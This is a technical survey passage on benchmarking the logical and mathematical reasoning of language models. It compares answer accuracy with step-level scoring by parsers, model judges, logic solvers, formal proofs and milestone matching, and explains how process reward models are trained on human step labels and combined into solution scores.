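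Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, fixed the imbalance for part of the benchmark. They used GPT-4o to write 3,600 new first-order problems at depths 1 to 4, with 100 for each rule or chain and equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. They published scores for two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. At every depth, both scored within two points of 50%, the score expected from guessing on a balanced set. These models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so their scores don't show how the 2024 models would have done on the new problems.

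### What the hand reading found

Patel and colleagues also read the chains of thought, mainly those that ended in wrong answers, to explain the patterns in the scores. GPT-4, ChatGPT and Gemini had mostly done better at depth 3 than at depth 2 on classical problems. About 27.4% of their failed chains at depth 2, and about 22% at depth 3, went wrong because the model mapped information incorrectly, either from the story to the conclusion or from one step to the next. The team attributes the drop to longer stories making the information easier to map.

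The evidence for this explanation is weak. Based on the accuracy scores, the three models gave about 230 wrong answers to classical-logic questions at depth 2 and 257 at depth 3. If the percentages cover all of these, a difference of five points could easily be due to chance. Most of the failed chains must also have had some other fault, and Patel and colleagues do not give a full breakdown.

Multi-LogiEval found no benefit from longer reasoning chains. At depth 5, ChatGPT's chains had an average length of 13.85, compared with 10.87 for GPT-4 and 8.85 for Gemini, and ChatGPT was the least accurate of the three on classical problems. But shorter chains weren't reliably better either, since GPT-4 wrote longer chains than Gemini and was more accurate. In first-order problems, models sometimes applied a general rule to the wrong property. In non-monotonic problems at depth 1, they had trouble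 drawing a conclusion from assumptions alone.

This reading is informal process-based evaluation, since it does not mark each step right or wrong or give each model a score. It concentrates on wrong answers, so it provides no false positive rate, which could be high on questions with only two possible answers.

### Letting a theorem prover do the reasoning

In a separate case study, Patel and colleagues had GPT-4 translate first-order logic problems into formulas for Prover9, an automated theorem prover. Prover9 makes no logical mistakes, so wrong answers should come from bad translations. GPT-4 did worse this way than when it reasoned in words. At depth 3, for example, it scored 38.9% with the prover and 71.9% without it.

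Between 14% and 23% of the translations at each depth did not run. For those that ran, accuracy ranged from 30.0% at depth 3 to 62.9% at depth 5. The rise at depth 5 could be misleading because only 35 translations ran at that depth. At depth 1, accuracy was higher over all problems (55.8%) than over those whose translations ran (51.5%), so accuracy on the problems that never reached the prover must have been higher still, at about 82%.

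Translation has since improved. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared the two methods on three other logic benchmarks, two of which use five-step problems. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored close to the maximum with chain of thought, and a solver typically added less than one percentage point. The solver helped more on artificial problems that needed 14 to 17 steps, where models retained 76.7% of their accuracy with a solver and 62.2% with chain of thought.

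A smaller study, *When Reasoning Collapses* (Ikramullah, Majeed and Lee, 2026), found problems at shallower depths. GPT-5 reached 90% at depth 4 on ProofWriter, one of the same three benchmarks, when asked for an answer directly. When asked to reason, its accuracy fell below that baseline after depth 2. The effect of depth thus seems to depend on the prompt and test set-up as well as on the model.

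### Newer models on logic benchmarks

Five-step deductions no longer seem to be the main obstacle for leading models. In *HyperLogic*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models on 200 problems from each of several existing benchmarks. ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles, SATBench turns logical formulas into puzzles, and FOLIO has stories that people wrote and then translated into logic. They also tested the models on HyperLogic-Base, their own set of 195 long Chinese problems, which gives credit only if every sub-question is right. The table shows accuracy in percent.

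| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| SATBench | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| LogicBench | 87.0 | 81.0 | 77.5 |
| FOLIO | 85.0 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| Multi-LogiEval | 81.0 | 79.5 | 69.0 |
| HyperLogic-Base | 77.6 | 45.6 | 51.8 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 69.0% on Multi-LogiEval, below the 72.6% that always answering "yes" would score on the full benchmark, although the sampling error on 200 problems is about ±6 points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about eight points above it.

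Many of the remaining "errors" on Multi-LogiEval are more likely to come from ambiguous stories, default conclusions that a model declines to draw, or mistakes in the answer key than from an inability to chain five short inferences. The same models solve nearly every ZebraLogic puzzle, yet scores are lower even on LogicBench, where each problem needs a single inference. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit of FOLIO that found 42.5% of its logical translations incorrect, and correcting the labels changed measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points. The students' low scores on Multi-LogiEval are consistent with a similar problem.

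Multi-LogiEval is unrelated to LogiEval, a benchmark of questions from exams such as the LSAT, the American law school admission test. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) introduced LogiEval, and the best model at the time scored about 80% on it.

### What a score for the path would need

Multi-LogiEval's rule chains already provide a reference solution in symbols. To score a model's reasoning against it, someone would have to add:

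- **The intermediate conclusions in words.** For Jessica, these include "she did not train consistently" and "she ate nutritious food".
- **A label for every step a model writes.** The label would record which premises and earlier steps it uses, whether it follows from them, and whether it is the first error.
- **A rule for extra, merged and missing steps.** GPT-4's chains at depth 5 were about twice as long as the five-rule solution, and an extra line isn't necessarily a mistake.
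- **A rule for other valid routes.** A model could skip the hypothetical syllogism in Jessica's problem and use modus tollens twice, first to show that her endurance did not improve and then to show that she did not train consistently. A grader that compared each line with the reference would wrongly reject the first of these steps.

A theorem prover could accept any valid line of reasoning, because it can test whether a step follows without comparing it to a reference. Both the story and each step would need to be translated accurately into formal logic, and translation was the weak point in the Prover9 study.

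Scoring the reasoning path as well as the answer can considerably change the assessment of even strong models. *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a benchmark that combines logic with arithmetic, reports both answer accuracy and process accuracy. On one of its harder settings, DeepSeek-R1 got 92.6% of the answers right but only 76.4% of the reasoning processes, and GPT-4o got 38.8% and 5.1%. The FineLogic benchmark reuses Multi-LogiEval's depth-4 and depth-5 problems to score written steps.

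## Benchmarks that score the reasoning path

A benchmark that scores written steps automatically needs something to check them against. Researchers have used known proofs, language-model judges, logic solvers and lists of computed intermediate results. The choice determines which faulty steps the benchmark accepts and which sound ones it rejects.

### Comparing steps with a known proof

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a set of artificial true-or-false questions. A program builds a small hierarchy of categories, generates a proof from it, and uses a simple grammar to turn both into English. In one problem, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and no carnivore is herbivorous. The model must decide whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. Many problems use invented words such as "wumpus" so that models can't rely on facts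 about animals learned in training. Every proof applies modus ponens one, three or five times.

The benchmark's sentences follow a known grammar, so a parser can turn each line of a model's chain of thought back into a formula. A program then labels each step for validity (whether it follows from earlier steps at all), atomicity (whether it takes exactly one inference), and utility (whether it belongs to the reference proof).

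| Step in the chain about Fae | Label |
|---|---|
| "Fae is a carnivore", then "Fae is not herbivorous" | Valid, atomic and useful |
| "Fae is a carnivore", then "Fae is a mammal" | Valid and atomic, but misleading |
| "Fae is a cat", then "Fae is a mammal" | Valid but not atomic, and misleading |
| "Every cat is not herbivorous" | "Broadly valid", since it needs a rule other than modus ponens |
| "Every carnivore is a cat" | Invalid |

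A proof counts as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, even if the proof also contains invalid steps that the path does not need. The strictest version of the score accepts only steps like the one in the top row, and the most lenient also accepts skipped steps and the additional rule.

Saparov and He tested models from the GPT-3 family in 48 experiments with 400 questions each. Only the strongest model, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. On five-step problems with invented words, 93.2% of its steps were valid by modus ponens alone and 5.9% were invalid. When its proofs failed, the first step that differed from the reference was usually valid but misleading. In Fae's case, the model would prove that she is a mammal, then a vertebrate, and never return to the question. A verifier that tested only validity would not flag the misleading step.

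Answer accuracy matched the lenient proof score fairly closely and the strict one poorly. Saparov and He concluded that answer accuracy is a reasonable measure of reasoning on these problems. That conclusion may depend on the distractor sentences they added to block shortcuts, and is less likely to hold for a benchmark like Multi-LogiEval, where the correct answer is usually "yes".

The method takes little compute, but it is exact only for text that fits the grammar. If the program cannot parse a sentence, it marks the sentence incorrect, so a model that wrote "being a cat, Fae must eat meat" would lose credit for a sound inference. In 2022, the prompt included eight worked examples to show the models which format to copy.

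### Using a language model as the judge

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, adapted these labels for FineLogic, which uses a language model instead of a parser. The model under test writes numbered steps and lists the facts and earlier results each step uses. GPT-4.1-mini receives only those premises and the step's conclusion. It outputs "true" or "false" for whether the premises entail the conclusion and, separately, for whether the inference is a single logical step.

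PrOntoQA's utility label requires a reference proof, so FineLogic instead labels a step relevant if a later step uses its conclusion. A chain passes on validity, relevance or atomicity only if every step passes on that criterion. The judge was right on over 98% of 200 steps that the researchers checked by hand, though a judge with even a 2% error rate would wrongly fail some long, sound chains.

The table shows results in percent. Except for the fine-tuned model in the last row, the models saw worked examples in the prompt.

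| Model | Multi-LogiEval answers | FLD answers | All steps valid | All relevant | All atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 58.3 | 7.6 | 56.2 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.6 | 77.3 | 13.1 | 33.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.4 | 41.0 | 4.5 | 17.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on written proofs | 71.3 | 67.5 | 40.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The step scores, which show GPT-4o reasoning validly on fewer than 8% of problems, probably do not come from Multi-LogiEval, where it gets 84% of answers right. Zhou and colleagues do not name a dataset beside the step scores, but the step format, the judge's prompts and the printed example all match FLD, a collection of artificial proofs with nonsense sentences. The FLD test problems need up to 19 steps. If the step scores do come from FLD, GPT-4o gets 58.3% of answers right there but reasons validly on 7.6% of problems, and the figures for DeepSeek-R1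 are 77.3% and 13.1%. These gaps are still large, but they provide little evidence about five-step problems.

Zhou and colleagues describe their Multi-LogiEval sample as the 390 propositional and first-order problems at depths 4 and 5, but Patel and colleagues' table lists only 330 such problems. Adding the 60 non-monotonic problems at those depths gives 390, so either the test included them or the reported count is wrong. Judging by Patel and colleagues' published baselines, always answering "yes" would score about 76% on the 390 problems and 81% on the 330. A score of 84% is therefore weak evidence of reasoning in either case.

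The fine-tuned Llama model produced many more fully valid chains than DeepSeek-R1 but got fewer FLD answers right. Its training data included FLD proofs, which list exactly what each step depends on. Since the judge receives only the premises a step names, a sound inference fails if the step omits a premise it relies on. The validity score thus probably measures how completely a model lists its premises as well as how logically it reasons.

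A step that fails on relevance or atomicity often contains no error. Zhou and colleagues print a GPT-4o chain in which one step confirms a result the model already had and the next combines several inferences, and many readers would accept both.

### Translating steps for a logic solver

A solver can check a step by calculation instead of relying on the judge's opinion, but the step must first be translated into formulas, a process called autoformalisation. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to each step while the model is still reasoning. It prompts the model to split each step into the premises it uses, any background knowledge (such as "a father is a parent") and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these parts, and the Z3 solver tests whether the conclusion follows.

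The test works by refutation. Let Φ be the translated premises and background knowledge, and q the conclusion. Then

Φ entails q exactly when Φ and "not q" cannot all be true together.

In the problem about Olivia the photographer, a sound step concludes that she did not shoot in the golden hours, from the premises that golden-hour photos would have won awards and that hers won none. To check the step, the solver assumes that she did shoot in the golden hours. Her photos would then have won awards, which contradicts the premise that they won none, so the step passes.

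The faulty chain concludes that Olivia focused on wildlife from the premises that wildlife photos never win and that her photos lost. The solver adds the opposite claim, that she did not focus on wildlife, to the premises and finds no contradiction, so the conclusion does not follow.

The result depends on which premises the step lists. The same bad inference would pass if the model listed every sentence of the story. In one chain that Hu and colleagues print, the model does list all 18 premises of a problem in its first step. The solver then shows that the conclusion follows from the problem, but not that the model's stated reason for it is good.

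Each step s receives a score called the solver-based backtracking reward:

SBR(s) = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem, the added background knowledge is acceptable and the formulas do not contradict one another. Otherwise it is 0. This check matters because a solver accepts whatever premises it receives, and contradictory premises entail everything. GPT-4o-mini judges whether the background knowledge is acceptable, so the score still relies partly on a language model.

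The verification score is 1 if the premises entail the conclusion. It is 0 if they entail its opposite or if the translation still does not run after several attempts. Undecided steps get partial credit because they may be correct but too hard for the solver. But the formula does not distinguish these steps from non sequiturs, whose premises neither prove nor refute the conclusion, so the inference about Olivia's wildlife photos would apparently get partial credit too.

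The model rewrites any step that scores below 0.8. For example, if λ were 0.5, a valid inference from an invented premise would score 0.5 and trigger a rewrite. When the allowed attempts run out, the system keeps the best version and moves on, so a finished chain can still contain steps that scored below 0.8.

Hu and colleagues report several measures. If a chain for problem x has T steps and K of them pass, its verified share is ρ = K/T. Averaged over all problems:

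- **Outcome accuracy** is the share of correct answers.
- **Unverified ratio** is the mean of 1 − ρ.
- **Verification-weighted accuracy** gives each correct answer a credit of ρ and each wrong answer zero.
- **Verified utility** counts a problem only if the answer is correct and every step passes.

### Why "unverified" does not mean "invalid"

The researchers also scored ordinary chains, written without any rewriting. These are some of the results on PrOntoQA, in percent:

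| Model | Correct answers | Unverified steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 100.0 | 11.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 99.0 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.0 | 34.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.0 | 18.9 |

Gemini's steps more likely went unverified because their wording or formatting was harder to translate, or because they left out premises, than because they were invalid. If they were invalid, Gemini would have reasoned more than three times as badly as Mistral while answering almost every question correctly, which is hard to believe for problems that need only modus ponens. In an extreme case, Qwen2.5-7B answered the science questions in QASC without giving any steps. Its reasoning was therefore counted as entirely unverified, although 87.7% of its answers were correct.

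Rewriting reduced Gemini's unverified share on PrOntoQA to 46.7% and left its accuracy at 99%. Some of the new steps may be better reasoning, but others may just be easier for GPT-4o-mini to translate. The same checker guides the rewriting and scores the result, so the score alone is not enough to tell better reasoning from easier translation.

The most visible translation error is a formula that does not run, as with some of GPT-4's translations for Prover9. A formula that runs but has the wrong meaning is harder to notice, and it can lead the solver to accept invalid inferences as well as reject valid ones. For example, if the translator renders "wildlife photos never win" as "photos lose if and only if they show wildlife", the bad inference about Olivia becomes valid and the solver accepts it.

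Mathematical solutions are also hard to translate, even at school level. *StepProof* (2025) reports that when a model formalised whole solutions to GSM8K word problems, only 5.3% passed the proof check, and finding a proof took about 215 seconds on average. Formalising step by step was faster and succeeded more often, but after ten attempts the system had validated at least part of the proof for only about half of the problems. Grade-school solutions are unlikely to contain that many errors, so most of the failures probably arose in translation or proof search.

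A model that translates a chain of thought may hide the chain's errors, for instance by leaving out a rule of the problem that the chain breaks. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by having a model extract the problem's facts and constraints before it receives the chain. Another model call then translates the chain into a small programming language. A program executes the calculations, checks that no step relies on a later one, and tests any constraints it can compute. A language-model judge checks deductions written in ordinary language.

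Extracting the constraints separately raised accuracy from 86.7% to 90.0% on 30 competition problems, a difference of one problem. It helped more on robot planning (88.4% to 94.7%) and slightly lowered accuracy on questions about family relationships. These figures measure final answers after the model has repaired its chain, so they don't show how often the step verdicts are right. In most of the comparisons with Llama-3.3-70B, some of the gains may simply come from feedback by a stronger model. The model that checked Llama's work scored 83% on the competition problems by itself, while Llama scored 3%.

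For Multi-LogiEval, a checker could take the premises from the formulas behind each story and translate only the model's own steps.

### Having the model write a formal proof

Another way to avoid translation errors is to have models write in a formal language from the start. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) does this with a benchmark called ProofGrid. Its main proof language is small enough to explain in a short prompt, unlike Lean, which models need to have seen extensively in training. The 15 tasks involve writing proofs, checking them, and restoring hidden or removed parts. The problems contain only abstract symbols, and a program checks every inference.

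Models with similar answer accuracy had very different proof scores. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 all scored between 87% and 92%. On one ProofGrid task, GPT-4.1 wrote correct proofs for 35% of the problems, DeepSeek 3.1 for 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 94%. On a harder task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, although o4-mini had scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME.

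Formal notation complicates scoring because a model can have a good argument and still break a rule of syntax. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a checker that tolerates minor surface deviations and reports the first substantive error. Using it, they found that leading models often planned a proof well but made mistakes in carrying it out. The choice between strict and tolerant checking affects what a ProofGrid score measures, as the choice between strict and lenient proof accuracy does in PrOntoQA.

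They also found that models often wrote an invalid inference in a proof but rejected the same inference when it appeared alone. A model's skill at judging steps is therefore a poor predictor of whether the steps it writes will be valid.

ProofGrid scores the finished proof, not any chain of thought the model writes while looking for it. A high score shows that the model can produce a valid argument in this notation, but not whether its ordinary-language explanations are equally sound.

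### Matching computed intermediate results

In engineering, many steps produce a number, and a program can check numbers without translating the sentences around them. *EngTrace* uses 150 templates, each a Python program that picks realistic values, writes a problem and computes every intermediate quantity in a reference solution. These quantities are called milestones. Eleven models each answered 15 versions of every problem. The main process score is

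milestone coverage = milestones reached / all milestones.

A response reaches a milestone if it states the value to within 0.5%, allowing for a change of units. When a program finds no match, a language-model judge receives the correct value and decides whether the response reached it.

Suppose a bar with a 4 cm by 5 cm cross-section carries a load of 10 kN. The reference solution computes the area, 0.002 m², and then the stress, 5 MPa. A model that uses a single formula and writes only "5 MPa" reaches one of the two milestones, although its method is valid. The judge may decide that the area was not needed, but the response still gets no credit for it. The program can also give credit wrongly, because it compares values without checking what they refer to. Coverage therefore measures how much of the reference solution appears in the response, not whether the reasoning is sound.

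The score is useful for wrong answers, which would otherwise all count as zero. Wrong answers from the four least accurate models still contained 46% to 59% of the milestones, and chance matches would account for at most 17.5%. Experts who read a sample of wrong answers from four models attributed most of them to calculation slips.

For correct answers, *EngTrace* adds two checks for flawed steps. A program recomputes each calculation it can read, and a judge then looks for errors in the other steps. To test these checks, three experts labelled the steps in each of 300 responses. Together, the checks found only 36% of the flawed steps that the experts marked in correct answers.

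The arithmetic flags are mostly reliable, since experts confirmed 171 of the 189 they ruled on. But when the researchers inserted 60 misstated rules into the reasoning behind correct answers, the deterministic checks flagged none, and each of four language-model judges detected at most about a third of them.

Flag rates also depend on how much working a model shows. The program flagged 23.2% of correct answers from Qwen3-235B, which showed about ten readable calculations per response, and 0.6% from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which showed about three. The difference is too large for the number of calculations alone to explain, but a model can lower its flag rate by writing out less of its arithmetic.

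### A process score without step judgements

Some scores that researchers describe as process-based do not measure reasoning steps. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (Abbasloo, 2025) presents SIEV, a Microsoft Research framework based on the philosopher Hegel's idea of thesis, antithesis and synthesis. A model answers a question, writes an opposing answer with reasons, and then reconciles the two. The synthesis score is the share of reconciled answers that are correct.

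All 21 models did worse after reconciliation, both on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. On GSM8K, GPT-5-chat fell from 96.4% on its first answers to 56.2%, while o3 fell only from 97.1% to 93.6%. These drops help show how easily a model abandons a correct answer. But the scores still measure only the accuracy of answers after a harder procedure, and no one checks whether any step is valid.

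A second measure, the dialectic score, combines the synthesis score S with C, the share of questions on which the opposing answer differs from the first. With the published settings, the formula is S × (0.7 + 0.3C). For GPT-5-chat, C is 0.852, so the score is 0.562 × 0.956, or about 53.7%. Abbasloo includes C so that a model cannot do well just by repeating itself. However, when the first answer to an arithmetic problem is correct, any different answer must be wrong. The measure therefore rewards models for arguing a false position when told to, which is a different skill from sound reasoning.

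### What each method certifies and what it costs

| Method | What a pass certifies | What it gets wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing (PrOntoQA) | The step follows under the benchmark's rules | Rejects sound steps in unfamiliar wording | Restricting problems to a simple grammar and logic |
| Language-model judge (FineLogic) | A judge thinks the listed premises entail the conclusion | Accepts or rejects steps through its own errors; fails steps that omit a premise | Two judge calls per step, plus checks by hand |
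| Translation and solver (LogicTrack) | The translated conclusion follows from the translated premises | Leaves sound steps unverified; can accept mistranslated ones | Translation, a fidelity check and solver time for every step |
| Formal proof (ProofGrid) | Every inference in the submitted proof is valid | Strict checking also fails proofs for slips in notation | Problems that models can solve in formal notation |
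| Milestones (*EngTrace*) | The expected values appear in the response | Misses misstated rules and valid alternative routes | Expert time to write and certify templates |

A parser or milestone matcher takes little compute to run on a new model, but someone must first design problems it can score. For *EngTrace*, three experts in each of five branches of engineering reviewed the problem templates over six rounds. In the first round, they rejected 15 of the 147 templates that had passed a screen by language models. A judge or solver can be used on existing problems with much less preparation, but it must run on every step of every response, and each new model's writing style may cause new errors.

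## Process reward models trained on human step labels

Parsers and logic solvers can check only the steps they can read or translate. A process reward model (PRM) can check steps written in ordinary prose, because it is a language model trained on examples to predict which steps people accept. Two papers established the method. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a PRM on grade-school word problems in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed in 2023 with harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels.

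Developers now use PRMs to rank finished solutions, guide a search while a model is still writing, and provide rewards in reinforcement learning, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The use of PRMs has spread from mathematics to code, robotics and web agents, and software now labels the steps in many newer training sets instead of people.

### From step labels to a chosen solution

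The basic method has four stages:

1. A language model, the generator, writes step-by-step solutions to a set of training problems.
2. People read the solutions and label the steps.
3. The PRM reads each solution and learns to predict the label at the end of every step.
4. On a new problem, the generator writes N solutions. The PRM scores their steps, a rule combines the step scores into one score per solution, and the program keeps the solution with the highest score.

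The last stage is best-of-N selection. It doesn't change the generator, so it can only help if at least one of the N solutions is right.

Let r_t be the probability the PRM gives that step t is correct, and let the label z_t be 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, write it for one solution as

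loss = −(1/T′) × Σ [z_t log r_t + (1 − z_t) log(1 − r_t)],

where the sum runs from step 1 to step T′, the first incorrect step (or the last step, if there are no errors). Only one of the two terms counts for any given step. If the PRM gives a sound step 0.95, the loss for that step is 0.05. If it gives a faulty step 0.95, the loss is 3.0, and at 0.60 it would be 0.9. Training therefore corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

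Lightman and colleagues used three labels instead of two, but the principle is the same. Their PRM reads a whole solution in a single pass and predicts a label after each step, which makes scoring fast. In tests by Lee and colleagues, verifiers that wrote a critique before their verdict took roughly 60 to 110 times as long per solution.

The two founding papers gave their labels slightly different meanings. Uesato and colleagues labelled whether all the steps so far were correct. Every step after the first major mistake therefore counts as incorrect, and the score after the last step applies to the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues labelled each step separately and stopped at the first error, so they needed a rule for combining the scores.

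### Combining the step scores

Lightman and colleagues compared two rules for a solution with T steps:

product = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_T

minimum = the lowest of r_1, …, r_T

The PRM trains only on steps whose preceding steps are all correct, so r_t estimates the probability that step t is correct given that the earlier ones are. The product of these values therefore estimates the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. Taking the minimum instead scores a solution by the step least likely to be correct.

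The rules can disagree, as this example shows:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| B | Four steps at 0.99, one at 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| A with two more sound steps | Twelve steps at 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

Both rules rank A above B. Adding just one more sound step to A makes the product rule rank B higher, even though the PRM assigns a 40% chance of error to one of B's steps.

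Under the product rule, every step that scores below 1 lowers the solution's score, even if the step is correct. This is reasonable if the scores are accurate. If one in twenty steps with a score of 0.95 is wrong, a solution with twelve steps at that score has a 46% chance of containing an error. But a PRM may give 0.95 to steps that are almost certainly right, and then the rule penalises a solution for writing out more steps. The result also depends on where the line breaks fall. If the generator had written the same twelve steps as six longer ones, each scoring 0.95, the product would be 0.74 instead of 0.54.

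Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that taking the product of the step scores is slightly biased against longer solutions, but they chose it because it did best in their tests. It selected a right answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 77.6% for the minimum step score, a difference of three problems out of 500.

The minimum has a different weakness, since it doesn't reflect whether a solution has one doubtful step or five. It also depends somewhat on length, because a longer solution gives the PRM more chances to score a sound step too low. In a related result, Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how errors vary and correlate, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For an outcome reward model (ORM), which scores the solution once, this error stays below a fixed limit.

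A geometric mean, the T-th root of the product, removes the automatic penalty for length. It gives A 0.95 at either length and B 0.90. *Grounding the Score* (2026), a study of problems with images, found this rule best or nearly best of the five it compared. However, one bad step may barely lower the score of a long solution. Nineteen steps at 0.99 and one at 0.10 have a geometric mean of 0.88, which is higher than the score of a short solution with 0.85 at every step. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found a slight advantage for the ordinary mean but still adopted the minimum, on the grounds that one error invalidates a proof.

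The best rule also depends on what the labels mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that the product and minimum suited PRMs trained on human labels, while the last step's score worked better for PRMs trained on automatic labels that estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Those estimates overlap from step to step, so multiplying them makes little sense. The choice doesn't always matter much. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the averages for the product and last-step rules differed by at most one percentage point with each of four generators.

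### Grade-school mathematics: a tie on answers, a gap in reasoning

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with human-written solutions. They measured final-answer error, the share of wrong answers, and reasoning error, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one incorrect step. People checked 200 right-answer solutions from each model to estimate the reasoning error.

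The researchers first applied the two kinds of feedback to the model that solves the problems. For outcome feedback, a model with 70 billion parameters wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers kept the solutions with correct answers, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. For process feedback, they trained the same base model to imitate the human-written solutions.

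They then compared ways of choosing among 96 solutions to each test problem. Majority voting picks the most common answer. With a reward model, they added up the scores of all solutions that shared an answer, took the answer with the highest total and kept its best-scoring solution. This worked slightly better than plain best-of-N selection. The table shows error rates in percent.

| Solver trained on | Selection by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
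|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Its own right-answer solutions | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Without a reward model, the two solvers were almost equally accurate, but the one trained with outcome feedback had a much higher reasoning error. Its accuracy on final answers is unsurprising, because outcome feedback directly rewards right answers. Outcome feedback also requires far less human input, with one to four tokens (word fragments) per problem for an answer, compared with hundreds for a written solution. But it does not penalize a bad step that still leads to the right answer.

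In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model must work out how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained with outcome feedback correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but in between it wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day". Outcome feedback depends only on the final answer, so the training would not have discouraged this nonsensical sentence.

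The exact reasoning error rates are uncertain. Two people checking the same solution with a correct final answer agreed 87% of the time on whether it was entirely correct, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.34, because most solutions were correct and they would often have agreed by chance. With majority voting, the solver trained with outcome feedback has a higher error rate than the other solver whether an error counts only when both people marked it (7.9% against 4.8%) or when at least one did (31.7% against 18.0%).

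Choosing between an ORM and a PRM made much less difference than choosing how to train the solver. The ORM had learned only from final answers, yet its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally to check it. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. The two reward models may also have been similar because the PRM began as a copy of the ORM. The researchers had only 1,560 labelled solutions, too few to train the PRM from scratch.

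Reward model scores were also useful for choosing which problems to leave unanswered. Skipping the 30% of problems with the lowest scores reduced final-answer error from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### PRM800K and how people labelled it

Lightman and colleagues moved to MATH, a set of competition problems, and used a version of GPT-4 as both the generator and the starting point for their reward models. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They collected almost 1.1 million labels but left out those for quality control and those on tasks that labellers could not complete.

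Labellers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it makes progress. A neutral step meets the same conditions but makes no progress. Every other step is negative. Suppose a solution has reached 5x = 2(3x − 7). Expanding the right side to 6x − 14 would be positive, restating the equation in words would be neutral, and expanding it to 6x − 7 would be negative. Elsewhere the paper describes neutral steps as ambiguous, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid.

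The ratings combine several criteria for a good step, including validity and utility. When scoring solutions, Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive, which removed most of the emphasis on progress. Counting them as negative made little difference to the results.

The labellers knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference solution that might have biased them towards one method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, and later tasks included hidden checks.

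In the main phase of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step, partly to simplify the comparison with outcome labels. If a solution is correct, both kinds of label indicate that every step is right (assuming a right answer means sound reasoning). If it is wrong, both indicate that there is an error, but only the step labels locate it. Stopping early also saved work. Without an answer key, a person has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong, so marking its location adds little effort.

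### Choosing which solutions to label

A PRM learns little from a solution with an obvious error, because it can probably already detect the error. Lightman and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the next examples for people to label. They looked for solutions with a wrong answer but a high PRM score. The PRM must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each of these, unless the answer checker was wrong. They did this for ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds.

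Only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a correct answer, but 73% of the steps are correct because wrong solutions often begin with correct steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that this surplus of correct labels makes PRMs score plausible but faulty steps too highly.

Repeating the human labelling without active learning would have been too expensive, so the researchers estimated the benefit of active learning in a simulation. They used the large PRM in place of human labellers to train much smaller reward models. A small model selected the solutions for each training set, of which 80% were the most convincing ones with wrong answers and the rest were the most convincing of those that remained. This selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. The researchers also tried retraining the selection model, but the process was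 unstable and brought no improvement.

### Solving 78% of problems by selection

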